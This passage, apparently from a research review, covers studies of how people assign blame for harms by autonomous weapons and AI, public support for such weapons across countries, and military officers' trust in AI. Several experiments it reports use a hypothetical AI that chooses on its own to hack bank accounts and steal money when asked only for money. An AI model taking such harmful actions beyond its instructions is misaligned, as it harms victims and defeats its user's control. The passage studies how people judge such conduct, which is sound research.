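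Joo's findings differ from Dawtry and Callan's on which perceived mental capacities matter. In Joo's survey, the belief that the AI had feelings and a personality predicted responsibility more strongly than the belief that it could plan. Dawtry and Callan found that perceived feelings explained none of the extra blame on robots. However, their participants attributed almost no feelings to robots or machines, so the responses varied too little to test the effect of feelings well. The result might be different for a weapon with a human name and voice.

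The machine's independence affects blame more when the story makes it explicit. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gave British and American readers a story about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts, and asked them to rate the user's and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. About 50 people read each version. When the user ordered the hacking, the user received 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user received 50 and the AI 74. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the ratings were 49 and 73, so this extra independence made almost no difference.

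Blame on the user therefore fell in a single step, when the machine rather than the person chose the harmful act. But only the user in the first version was a criminal, so part of the drop from 87 to 50 comes from the user's intentions. The military equivalent would compare a commander who orders an attack on civilians with one whose lawful order leads to a massacre. Dawtry and Callan's officer gave a lawful order in both versions, which may be why the blame on him did not change.

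Blame does shift toward the machine, as predicted, but usually by less than predicted. People blame a machine more when it seems more independent, but in an unclear case they blame an armed robot less than they blame the people who sent it.

### Who made the mistake

In a human-machine team, either member or both can make the mistake. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, readers blamed the agent that had broken a norm more than the agent that had followed it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more readers blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agent was human or machine. The results combine all three domains, so they do not show how strongly the pattern holds for military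 stories alone.

Equal treatment seems to conflict with Kneer and Christen's finding that people held the human pilot far more responsible than the AI, and with research on cars in which a human and a computer share the driving. That research is civilian, but it distinguishes cases that the military stories combine. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can take over. Either could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car kills a pedestrian. In some, the main driver steers correctly but the second driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second driver errs. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both err.

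When only one driver had erred, that driver received 58 to 64 points more on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility. Whether the driver was a human or a machine changed the rating by only two or three points, a difference the researchers did not consider reliable. This agrees with Meier and colleagues. When both had erred, the human received about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies. The machine's rating was lower because a human shared the fault. In the study that compared four pairs of drivers, a machine main driver received 57 when a human monitored it and 68 when another machine did.

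Much of the apparent conflict is therefore explained by who erred. The size of the human's extra share of blame is less certain than these first figures suggest. In a version that looked like a newspaper article, the gap was 11 points. When Awad and colleagues repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The human still received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but a difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale would do an operator little harm.

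A likely cause of Kneer and Christen's result is that the bombing was a deliberate crime, while the car crashes were errors. Shared fault does not explain it, because only the pilot had done wrong. Carro and Lagnado's stories show the same pattern. When they swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the banks, the human received about 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. Readers may see a full intention to do wrong in a human but only a weaker form of it in a machine. An honest mistake needs no such intention, so the difference in blame would shrink.

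The family in the misidentified van died because the software mislabeled the van and the operator mistakenly approved the label. The results on shared control suggest that the public would blame her somewhat more than the software, even if each had contributed equally. They would also blame her more simply because she could have refused. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people held humans more responsible for an AI's mistake if the humans could in theory have taken control, even when they lacked the time or ability. Elish's argument about the moral crumple zone predicts this result.

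All of this evidence about shared fault and manual modes comes from civilian studies. Neither the scenario with the surrendering soldiers nor the one with the raid on the compound includes a person who has 20 seconds to check a label. Among military studies, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) did vary the autonomy of drones and measure blame of their operators, along with public trust and support for the use of force.

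### Handing the job to a machine

In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared soldiers who caused a harm with soldiers who had left the same duty entirely to an autonomous robot. Participants put more blame on the soldiers who acted themselves. As the soldier became less involved in the harm, or knew less about the programming that led to it, blame shifted to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The pattern was the same for drivers and automated cars.

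Matthias is right that people blame the user less as the user loses control and knowledge. But they shift that blame to the people who made the machine, as Danaher expected.

A medical experiment found a similar change when the operator was taken out of the loop. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two studies with 780 people in which an AI system called Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first study, a nurse has to authorise each decision, can intervene only when necessary, or has no part in decisions after deployment. Participants rated the nurse about the same in the first two arrangements, but her rating changed by more than 1.39 standard deviations in the third. The ratings of the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it changed by more than 0.73 standard deviations. Participants were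 probably shifting responsibility from the nurse to the IT staff and the board. The AI's rating was effectively the same in all three arrangements.

The distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is central to military policy, but these readers ignored it when assigning blame. If they are typical, people would blame a Patriot crew that could only stop a wrongful engagement, because the battery was in automatic mode, as much as a crew that approved one.

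The second study added design failures to some versions of the scenario. In these, the system did not respond to the reasons that the people concerned would consider decisive, or nobody involved properly understood its limits. Participants then held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but did not hold the nurse any less responsible. The public may therefore still hold an operator close to the harm responsible even after an inquiry shows that the designers did poor work.

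To study blame on makers more closely, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Readers rated the developer's causal role and blame about equally in both. This goes against the expectation that makers are blamed most when somebody ignored a warning, and it suggests that readers see not looking for a danger as about as bad as finding it and carrying on. But the versions also differed in whether the user had asked for the hacking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's testing. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially the user who had asked only for money, and left those of the AI largely unchanged.

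The commander who ignored the report about vans in rain is in much the same position as that developer, except that he also gave the order. The results for General Smith suggest that readers would blame the commander more for sending a machine than for sending a soldier, because most readers think a machine can only partly answer for its actions.

### Ratings and shares

Researchers disagree about whether blaming a machine reduces the blame on humans, partly because they measure blame differently. Dawtry and Callan's readers rated each party separately, so they could blame the robot more without blaming the officer less. Joo's 180 survey respondents had to divide 100% among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average they gave the AI 7.8%, the programmer 40.5%, the company 34.8% and the government 16.9%. Each additional point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale,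 was associated with 3.8 percentage points more for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. Because the total was fixed, a larger share for the AI had to reduce another party's share, and the data could show only which party's share fell.

Converting Dawtry and Callan's ratings into shares shows how much difference this makes. A rating of 1 meant the reader strongly disagreed that the party was to blame, so it is reasonable to subtract 1 from each average and divide by the total.

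| Party | Rating, less sophisticated robot | Rating, more sophisticated robot | Share, less sophisticated robot | Share, more sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 | 20% | 25% |
| Officer | 5.03 | 5.02 | 41% | 39% |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 | 39% | 36% |

The officer's rating is the same in both versions, but his share of the blame falls by two points because the robot's rating is higher. A newspaper could accurately report that people put a smaller share of the blame on officers when robots are more capable, even if no participant blamed an officer less. People asked to divide up blame directly might not give exactly these shares, but their shares would also have to add up to the whole, so a larger share for the robot would leave less for the others.

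Shares of blame are the right measure when a fixed sum must be divided, such as damages among defendants in a court case. Separate ratings for each person are better for criminal guilt or professional disgrace, since two people can both deserve to lose their jobs.

The way blame is measured does not fully explain the results. McManus and colleagues used both kinds of measure and found the same shift in blame from soldiers to makers. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales throughout, and blame on one party still fell when the scenario included another. In their most striking example, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 although the user had done the same as before. Readers seem to divide blame to some extent even when the scales do not require it. This could be the compensatory pattern that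 Meier and colleagues found, and it would favour any army or company that can describe its system as having many parts.

### Judging without stakes

All these readers knew, or could easily guess, that nobody had died. Awad and colleagues point out that hypothetical and real moral choices are known to differ mostly in what people would do themselves, and less in how they judge others. This is somewhat reassuring, since these experiments ask for judgements of others. But the public would learn of a real strike from video of the bodies, a military spokesman's account and politicians' opinions, any of which could outweigh an effect of a third of a standard deviation.

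The stories also describe systems that few readers have used or seen. Dawtry and Callan note that it takes expertise to understand why a robot behaves as it does, and that most people rely instead on what they know about human minds. This would explain why a label or a hobby can change the ratings. The ratings may therefore shift as people gain experience with such weapons, and soldiers who have worked with them might already judge differently from the internet users who took part.

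The samples also come from a narrow range of countries. Kneer and Christen caution that their three countries are all educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and Dawtry and Callan recruited in North America and Britain. Few of the participants are likely to live where such strikes happen, and a family that lost someone in the van may care much less than they do about whether the software or the operator chose the target.

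It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues compare it to blaming a forest fire for driving residents from their homes, which accuses nobody. They also found that readers gave similar ratings to a car and to the company that made it, so some may have had the company in mind. Kneer and Christen tried to exclude the forest-fire meaning by asking about causal responsibility before moral responsibility, and the average answers to the two questions differed. Their study does not settle whether readers believe that the machine has bad intentions or only talk as if it did.

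Finally, rating blame in an experiment has no consequences for anyone. Joo notes that someone who blames a person risks accusing an innocent one, while an AI suffers nothing from a false accusation, which makes it a convenient target. Ratings of blame may also predict penalties poorly. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person, although participants in their own study held the general more responsible when he sent an AI. People who take part in a task also have a stake in it that readers of a scenario lack. Joo cites research in which people who made joint decisions with an AI tended to credit themselves with the good outcomes and blame the AI for the bad ones.

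## Survey experiments on public trust and support

An army may have to stop using a weapon that loses public support, whatever a court or an inquiry decides. Survey experiments test what raises or lowers that support by randomly varying the scenarios shown to respondents in an opinion poll. In most of these studies, respondents say whether they would accept a weapon that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas in the blame experiments they judge a case after the harm has occurred.

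### Trust in the machine and trust in its operator

Zwald and colleagues ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much a military system did by itself, from full human control to full autonomy. They measured support for the use of force, trust in the system's reliability, and interpersonal trust, the kind people place in another person. They also measured how much people blamed a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

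Trust in reliability hardly changed with the degree of autonomy. As the machine took over more of the work, respondents blamed the operator less and also had less interpersonal trust in the operator, a kind of trust closer to moral trust than to trust in performance.

The declines in trust and blame make sense if people see the operator as accountable for the attack. As she hands over more of the decision, they have less to blame her for, but also less reason to count on her judgement and restraint. This is only an interpretation. The experiments varied the degree of autonomy, and trust and blame both changed, but the results do not show that either change caused the other.

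In a survey for a University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, people tended to blame the human for civilian deaths regardless of the level of automation. This seems to conflict with the previous result on blame. The two results are compatible if blame on the human shrinks as autonomy grows but stays larger than blame on the machine. Dawtry and Callan's readers similarly blamed the officer and the operator more than even the more capable robot.

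The declines in trust and blame do not establish how autonomy affects support for the use of force, because less blame on operators might make a strike easier to accept, while less trust in them might make it harder. Zwald and colleagues' main findings concern trust and blame, so the clearest evidence on support comes from experiments that asked people to accept or reject particular weapons.

### How much the description matters

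In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about fully autonomous weapons and invited them to explain why in their own words. Most opposed the weapons, including most of the military personnel in the sample, she recalls in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asked a version of her question in an experiment published in *Research & Politics* in 2016. He used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a nationally representative sample. Among participants who received no further information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

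Other participants first read about how the weapons would be used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, gives the results at the two extremes. Support was 61% when the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were for offensive use and worked no better. Support also rose when participants read that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons.

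The 41% is close to the 38% who supported the weapons with no context. People who know nothing about a new weapon may therefore assume that it offers no particular advantage, and become more favourable when told that it does.

Carpenter objected that the experiment tested only favourable information. She wrote that no version mentioned drawbacks such as civilian deaths or malfunctions, so nobody could know how much these would have changed the results. Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that he would expect unfavourable information to increase opposition. Because Carpenter had already found opposition, he wanted to know whether favourable information could reduce it. Some of his participants also read that the weapons were no more effective than others, so not every version was favourable.

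Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed more deeply about which answer counts as a person's opinion. Carpenter preferred the answer to a neutral question. Horowitz pointed out that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so a neutral question may collect "non-attitudes", answers that people make up on the spot. Politicians and campaigners will eventually give people context, and Horowitz's experiment imitates one side of that debate. It shows that opinions can change, but not what people would think after hearing both sides.

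### Error, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they make too many mistakes, that nobody can answer for those mistakes, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. In an online survey in June 2022, 999 American adults read about a United Nations-mandated operation against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander has intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between a drone whose human pilot chooses the target and one that uses a computer program to choose it. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

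The control group received no information about how often the drones misidentified civilians, and only 7% of them preferred the autonomous drone. Three other groups read figures from earlier operations in which the risk of misidentification was the same for both drones, or somewhat or much higher for the remote-controlled drone.

The researchers report the changes as odds ratios. Odds compare the people who chose an option with those who did not, so 7% is 7 to 93. Stating that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone, which implies a rise from 7% to about 13%. Making the remote-controlled drone somewhat riskier for civilians multiplied the odds by a further 10.24, which implies about 61%. Making it much riskier multiplied them by only 1.24 more, which implies about 66%, and this last increase could be due to chance.

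The jump from 13% to 61% is much larger than anything in the blame experiments. But about a third of participants still wanted a human pilot even when that choice was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of them probably object to machines killing at all, and others may not have believed the figures.

The doubling from the control group to the equal-risk group suggests that some people assume the machine is more dangerous unless they learn otherwise. A separate survey confirmed this: 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Even those who thought the risks roughly equal still tended to prefer the human pilot.

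These estimates seem to conflict with Zwald and colleagues' finding that autonomy hardly affects trust in reliability, but the questions differ. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked each person to rate both drones, which invites comparison, and asked only about mistaking civilians for insurgents. People may trust a machine to fly well and hit its target but doubt that it can tell civilians and insurgents apart.

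Telling people that officers were responsible had no measurable effect. One group read that the risks were equal, and that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise them and would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. However, the two groups together had only 391 people, and few of them chose the autonomous drone, so the comparison would often miss an increase of less than about ten percentage points.

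The evidence on dignity is weaker because the researchers measured people's concern about it instead of varying it. A month later, 836 of the original participants rated three statements: that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and that an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Participants who agreed more strongly were less likely to prefer the autonomous drone, but the link weakened when that drone was safer for civilians. The second statement also comes close to restating the preference it is supposed to explain.

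In another survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the two drones in terms of human dignity, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to. Many people apparently object morally to killing by machine but do not think of it in terms of the victim's dignity. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers a 2015 poll in which 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one, so some of the aversion extends to being the target.

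Nearly all of these experiments used American participants, and the enemies were often terrorists or insurgents, whom people may be more willing to see attacked by any means. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, therefore surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the information about targeting risk and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague, where some of the authors work, reports in its summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, that people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, and support was highest in China.

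### Whether blame affects support

The results on responsibility are surprising because many people do expect autonomous weapons to make accountability harder. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone than by the remote-controlled one, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite, about 53% of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable.

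People who saw a difference in accountability were no more likely to reject the autonomous drone than people who saw none. When participants explained their choice in their own words, they often mentioned mistakes but rarely responsibility. They may endorse a concern when they see it on a list even if it did not affect their choice.

The researchers suggest that people may already assume someone will answer for the deaths, or that one sentence about accountable officers was not enough to reassure them. The first explanation fits the blame experiments. Kneer and Christen's participants held General Smith more responsible when he sent an AI than when he sent a human pilot. A promise that the commander will be accountable does little to reassure people who already expect to blame him.

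Support depended mainly on expected results. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked the same 1,037 people to compare the two drones on eight points, including cost, military effectiveness and accountability. Three of these predicted a preference for the autonomous drone: a lower chance of misidentifying targets, a better chance of completing the mission, and the belief that killing by computer program was more ethical. But that analysis used only about 160 people. If 7% of them chose the autonomous drone, as in the control group of the main experiment, only about 11 people did so, which is too few to rule out a role for blame.

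The evidence so far suggests that worry about blame usually accompanies opposition to autonomous weapons but does little to cause it, at least before a weapon has killed anyone by mistake. Participants in the Nigerian scenario chose a drone before any villagers had been killed. They might care much more about accountability after a real strike with named victims and an army that refuses to identify a culprit. An experiment could test this by describing a wrongful strike, randomly varying whether anyone is held accountable, and asking about support for further use of the weapon.

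### Principled and conditional opposition

Better accuracy would persuade only people whose opposition to autonomous weapons depends on accuracy. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of an opinion about these weapons depends on whether the person holds it as a moral conviction and whether it concerns what the weapon is or what it does. Together, these two distinctions produce four kinds of reasoning, which Horowitz and Maxey named in a 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the article.

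| | About what the weapon is | About what the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral instinct: "A machine must never decide to kill a person." | Moral outcome: "It will kill too many civilians." |
| No moral conviction | Technology sceptic: "I don't trust this kind of technology." | Operational outcome: "It won't work well enough to be worth having." |

Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme with two waves of a large American election survey. They found that moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

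A moral objection can therefore be conditional. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because she thinks they will kill more civilians has a moral reason, but she should change her mind if they kill fewer. People in the "moral instinct" group have no reason to change their minds, however good the weapons become. The Nigerian experiment seems to have included both types. About half the participants switched to the autonomous drone once it was somewhat safer for civilians, and about a third still chose the human pilot even when he was much more dangerous.

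### Military AI in nine countries

Fully autonomous weapons are only a small part of what armies do with AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six uses of military AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses combined two levels of lethality with three levels of automation.

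| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for future air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

The first two columns both describe software that advises a human. They differ mainly in how close the advice is to action, so the largest change in control is between the second column and the third.

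In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six. Removing the human reduced support more when the system could kill than when it could not. But people did not generally reject the lethal uses. The average rating for the autonomous lethal system fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In one place, the paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 instead of 4.

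The item's wording probably increased support. It describes a defence system that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield" and mentions no village or civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

The researchers then tested which general attitudes were associated with support for the six uses taken together. The belief that AI benefits society had the strongest association. They measured it with four statements on matters such as economic growth and crisis management, none of them about weapons. Each additional point on this scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, after controlling for the other attitudes and for age, gender and education.

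Hawkishness, the belief that military force is sometimes necessary and that a country needs a strong military, came second (b = 0.17). Principled opposition, the view that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control, was almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall (b = -0.01).

In an analysis not planned in advance, principled opposition was associated with lower support for one use, the autonomous lethal system (-0.17 on a standardised scale). The belief that AI is beneficial was a much stronger predictor (0.74 on the same scale). People who strongly object to killing by machine therefore object to that use but not to satellite analysis or evacuation planning.

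Two results went against the researchers' expectations. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI (b = 0.10), as were people with more confidence in international rules and institutions (b = 0.10). Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may also think their country cannot do without it, or may just see AI as important. Another possible cause is that some people give high ratings to almost any statement, which would create a positive correlation between unrelated scales and could hide part of the effect of principled opposition.

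Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI. Germans, for example, differed from one another far more than the average German differed from the average American. Support was higher in China and Taiwan. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of it.

All of these are correlations measured at one point in time, so they cannot show that optimism about AI causes support for its military use. If it does, public acceptance of targeting software may depend more on people's experience with civilian AI than on the army's record.

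### Public conscience and the law

Campaigners use polls like these to argue that autonomous weapons are already unlawful under the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention and reappears in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Where treaties do not regulate a weapon or practice, the clause refers to principles that include the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons and that the public considers them morally unacceptable, so using them would violate the clause. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*.

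The second step is an empirical claim that the surveys can test. Horowitz concluded from his 2016 experiment that it was too early to make this claim, because opposition that weakens when people hear about a weapon's benefits may not be a settled judgement. Carpenter replied that Horowitz had asked about military usefulness, whereas conscience is what people think is right. She compared this with torture. Some Americans were more likely to say they supported torture when a survey question assumed that it worked and that a bomb was about to go off, but a majority still opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

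In a longer version of his reply, Horowitz answered that the clause does not limit conscience to judgements that ignore consequences. Protecting civilians can be a moral reason to use a weapon as well as to ban it.

According to an article on the political science site Good Authority, people who supported the weapons in Carpenter's own survey spoke mostly of protecting American troops and rarely made humanitarian arguments. This supports her view that the favourable opinions reflected self-interest more than conscience.

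The later experiments make her case harder to defend. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told participants how often each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, a humanitarian consideration rather than a military one. Support for the autonomous drone rose far more than it had in Horowitz's study. Many people, then, seem to object on grounds of conscience to whichever weapon kills more civilians, and they assume that this is the autonomous one.

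Moral objections to autonomous weapons are also less widely shared than the headline poll figures suggest. In the Ipsos polling that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite, about 61% of people opposed autonomous weapons, and about 66% of those opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line". Together, these figures mean that about 40% of everyone polled raised this objection, which is a large minority.

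In all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues studied, people accepted autonomous killing less than any other military use of AI. The surveys do not support the claim that the public would reject autonomous weapons no matter how well they worked. A ban justified by the weapons' inaccuracy could therefore lose public support if the weapons became more accurate. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka advise campaigners to combine arguments about accidents with arguments about the immorality of killing by machine.

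Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause gives public opinion any legal force, and even if it does, opinion polls may not be the right evidence of conscience. But public conscience has influenced negotiations to prohibit other weapons, and governments may respond to public opposition even if courts would not treat it as law.

### Wording, samples and timing

Estimates of public support vary widely because researchers ask different questions, as two further polls show. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 18,795 people said how they felt about using these weapons in war. In a poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Americans were asked about developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons (ITIF, 2026).

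| Source | What Americans answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka | Which drone should the commander use? (no risk information) | 7% chose the autonomous drone |
| ITIF | Do you support developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons? | 21% did |
| Ipsos | Do you support using autonomous weapons in war? | 24% did, 52% were opposed |
| Horowitz | A similar question, with no context | 38% did, 48% were opposed |

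The 7% is much lower than the other figures, probably because participants had an alternative. Someone may accept an autonomous weapon in principle but still prefer a human pilot when one is available. In a real war, the alternative might be a pilot whose radio link is jammed, or no attack at all, and that choice could produce a different figure. The surveys also differ in sample and date, so question wording does not explain every difference.

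Participants usually knew about the weapon only from a paragraph of text. They accepted or rejected a risk figure that the researchers presented as a fact from earlier operations. In a war, the army would supply that figure and its enemies would dispute it. The large effect of accuracy on support therefore shows what people would think if they believed the figure, and armies may find it hard to convince them.

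Most of the experiments also took place in the United States, although opinion elsewhere can be very different. In the Ipsos poll, 50% of people in India supported using the weapons and 37% opposed it, while in Israel 41% supported it and 41% opposed it. Jungherr and colleagues note that the nine countries they studied do not include India, Israel, Ukraine or Russia.

Opinion also changes over time, and not always in the same direction. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that Americans' average support for autonomous weapons fell from 2.20 in 2018 to 2.03 in 2020, when support for autonomous surgery, vehicles and cyber defence was at least 2.36. A 2024 study in Japan found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology.

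The nine-country survey finished before the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, in which AI reportedly helped to select targets and which led to reports of civilian deaths. In January, respondents most disliked a weapon that kills without human intervention, but in every country they rated software that proposes targets for air strikes, the kind reportedly used in Iran, above the midpoint of the scale. At the time, most of them had no reason to connect such software with civilian deaths, so the ratings may already be out of date.

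## What soldiers and officers say about trusting machines

Unlike most people who answer opinion polls, soldiers may have to work beside an autonomous weapon, approve its targets or explain why it hit the wrong house. Researchers have therefore put similar questions to service members. The most detailed findings come from Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College.

### Nine attributes of a weapon

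A general question such as "Do you trust AI weapons?" leaves each officer to imagine a different weapon. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher instead describes the weapon as a list of attributes, and a computer picks a value for each one at random. Each respondent judges several of these profiles. Lushenko asked officers to rate the profiles one at a time, though many such experiments ask people to choose between two.

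Because the attributes vary independently, the researcher can compare the average rating of fully autonomous weapons with that of weapons under partial human control. Differences in the other attributes roughly cancel out. The gap between the two averages is the average marginal component effect, meaning how much a change in one attribute alters the rating on average.

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers in October 2023 at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine profiles from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

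| Attribute | Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | From partial human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |
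| US soldiers saved | From 0–2 to 200–220 | Positive |
| Platform | Between air, ground and space | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | Between rivals, allies and partners | No clear effect |

An effect of −0.31 is about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, far larger than any other effect. The size of an effect depends on the range of values the researcher chose, so this does not prove that officers care most about civilians. The death toll ranged from almost zero to more than a thousand, while precision never fell below "moderate". A study with a maximum of 20 deaths would probably have found a smaller effect.

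Precision raised officers' trust even though the profiles stated the death toll separately. Officers may value accuracy for its military benefits, or may doubt that an imprecise weapon will keep the death toll low. Because the profiles' features varied independently, some combinations were odd, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko defends these as a fair imitation of the uncertainty in military planning.

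Full autonomy lowered trust by a further 0.12 when the system was used for strikes. Officers also had less trust in any system that killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it helped the mission. One officer would distrust a system that killed a thousand civilians to save two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans.

Lushenko stresses that officers are sceptical of AI, but their average ratings show mild trust. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 and systems under shared control 0.68. Only systems with the highest civilian death toll, which averaged 0.47, fell below the neutral point. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those under shared control, so more human control did not always bring more trust.

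He also emphasises international regulation. Officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, but international rules averaged 0.67 and American rules 0.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that a technology will perform reliably, which is performance trust. But officers' answers changed substantially with civilian deaths and legal oversight, which also bear on moral trust. Because officers rated only "trust", the experiment cannot separate performance trust from moral trust.

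Lushenko almost certainly reported the same survey in two publications, which quote the same comments from officers and describe the same design. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he presents the results as evidence about partnering with machines on the battlefield. In the 2026 paper, he presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the survey's profiles describe strikes and communications relays, not software that advises a president. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably weigh similar factors at every level of war, and suggests that other researchers test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

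The survey produced more than 800 ratings, but how far the results generalize depends more on the number of officers surveyed. The officers were fairly consistent, giving the same answer 87% of the time when a profile was repeated. They were a convenience sample from two selective schools, and a colleague of their instructors asked the questions. Lushenko removed identifying details from the data, which should have made it easier for them to answer honestly.

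### Approving weapons they do not trust

In a second experiment at the two colleges that month, Lushenko measured trust and support separately (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). He varied whether the AI made tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the whole war, and whether a human or a machine had oversight.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
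|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | "Centaur": people direct machines in combat | "Minotaur": machines direct people in combat |
| Strategic decisions | "Mosaic": software helps people plan the war | "Singleton": an AI acts as the general |

Each officer read about one of these types or a baseline description that specified neither feature. Officers trusted the AI general least, 18.8% less than the baseline, and their support for it was lower by almost the same amount. Trust in software that helps people plan a war was 10.5% below the baseline.

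Minotaur warfare was the exception. Support for it was about 6.5% above the baseline, higher than for any other type, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox". He also reports that both trust and support were far lower overall than the excitement about military AI would suggest.

In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he attributes this to military culture. He says senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their leaders present AI as essential to beating a strong enemy. Officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they would not have chosen.

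A simpler explanation, which involves no paradox, is that trusting a system and supporting its adoption are separate judgments. An officer can doubt that a targeting system will work reliably and still want the army to have it, because he expects a slower army to lose. Lushenko himself suggests that officers value the shorter time between finding a target and attacking it.

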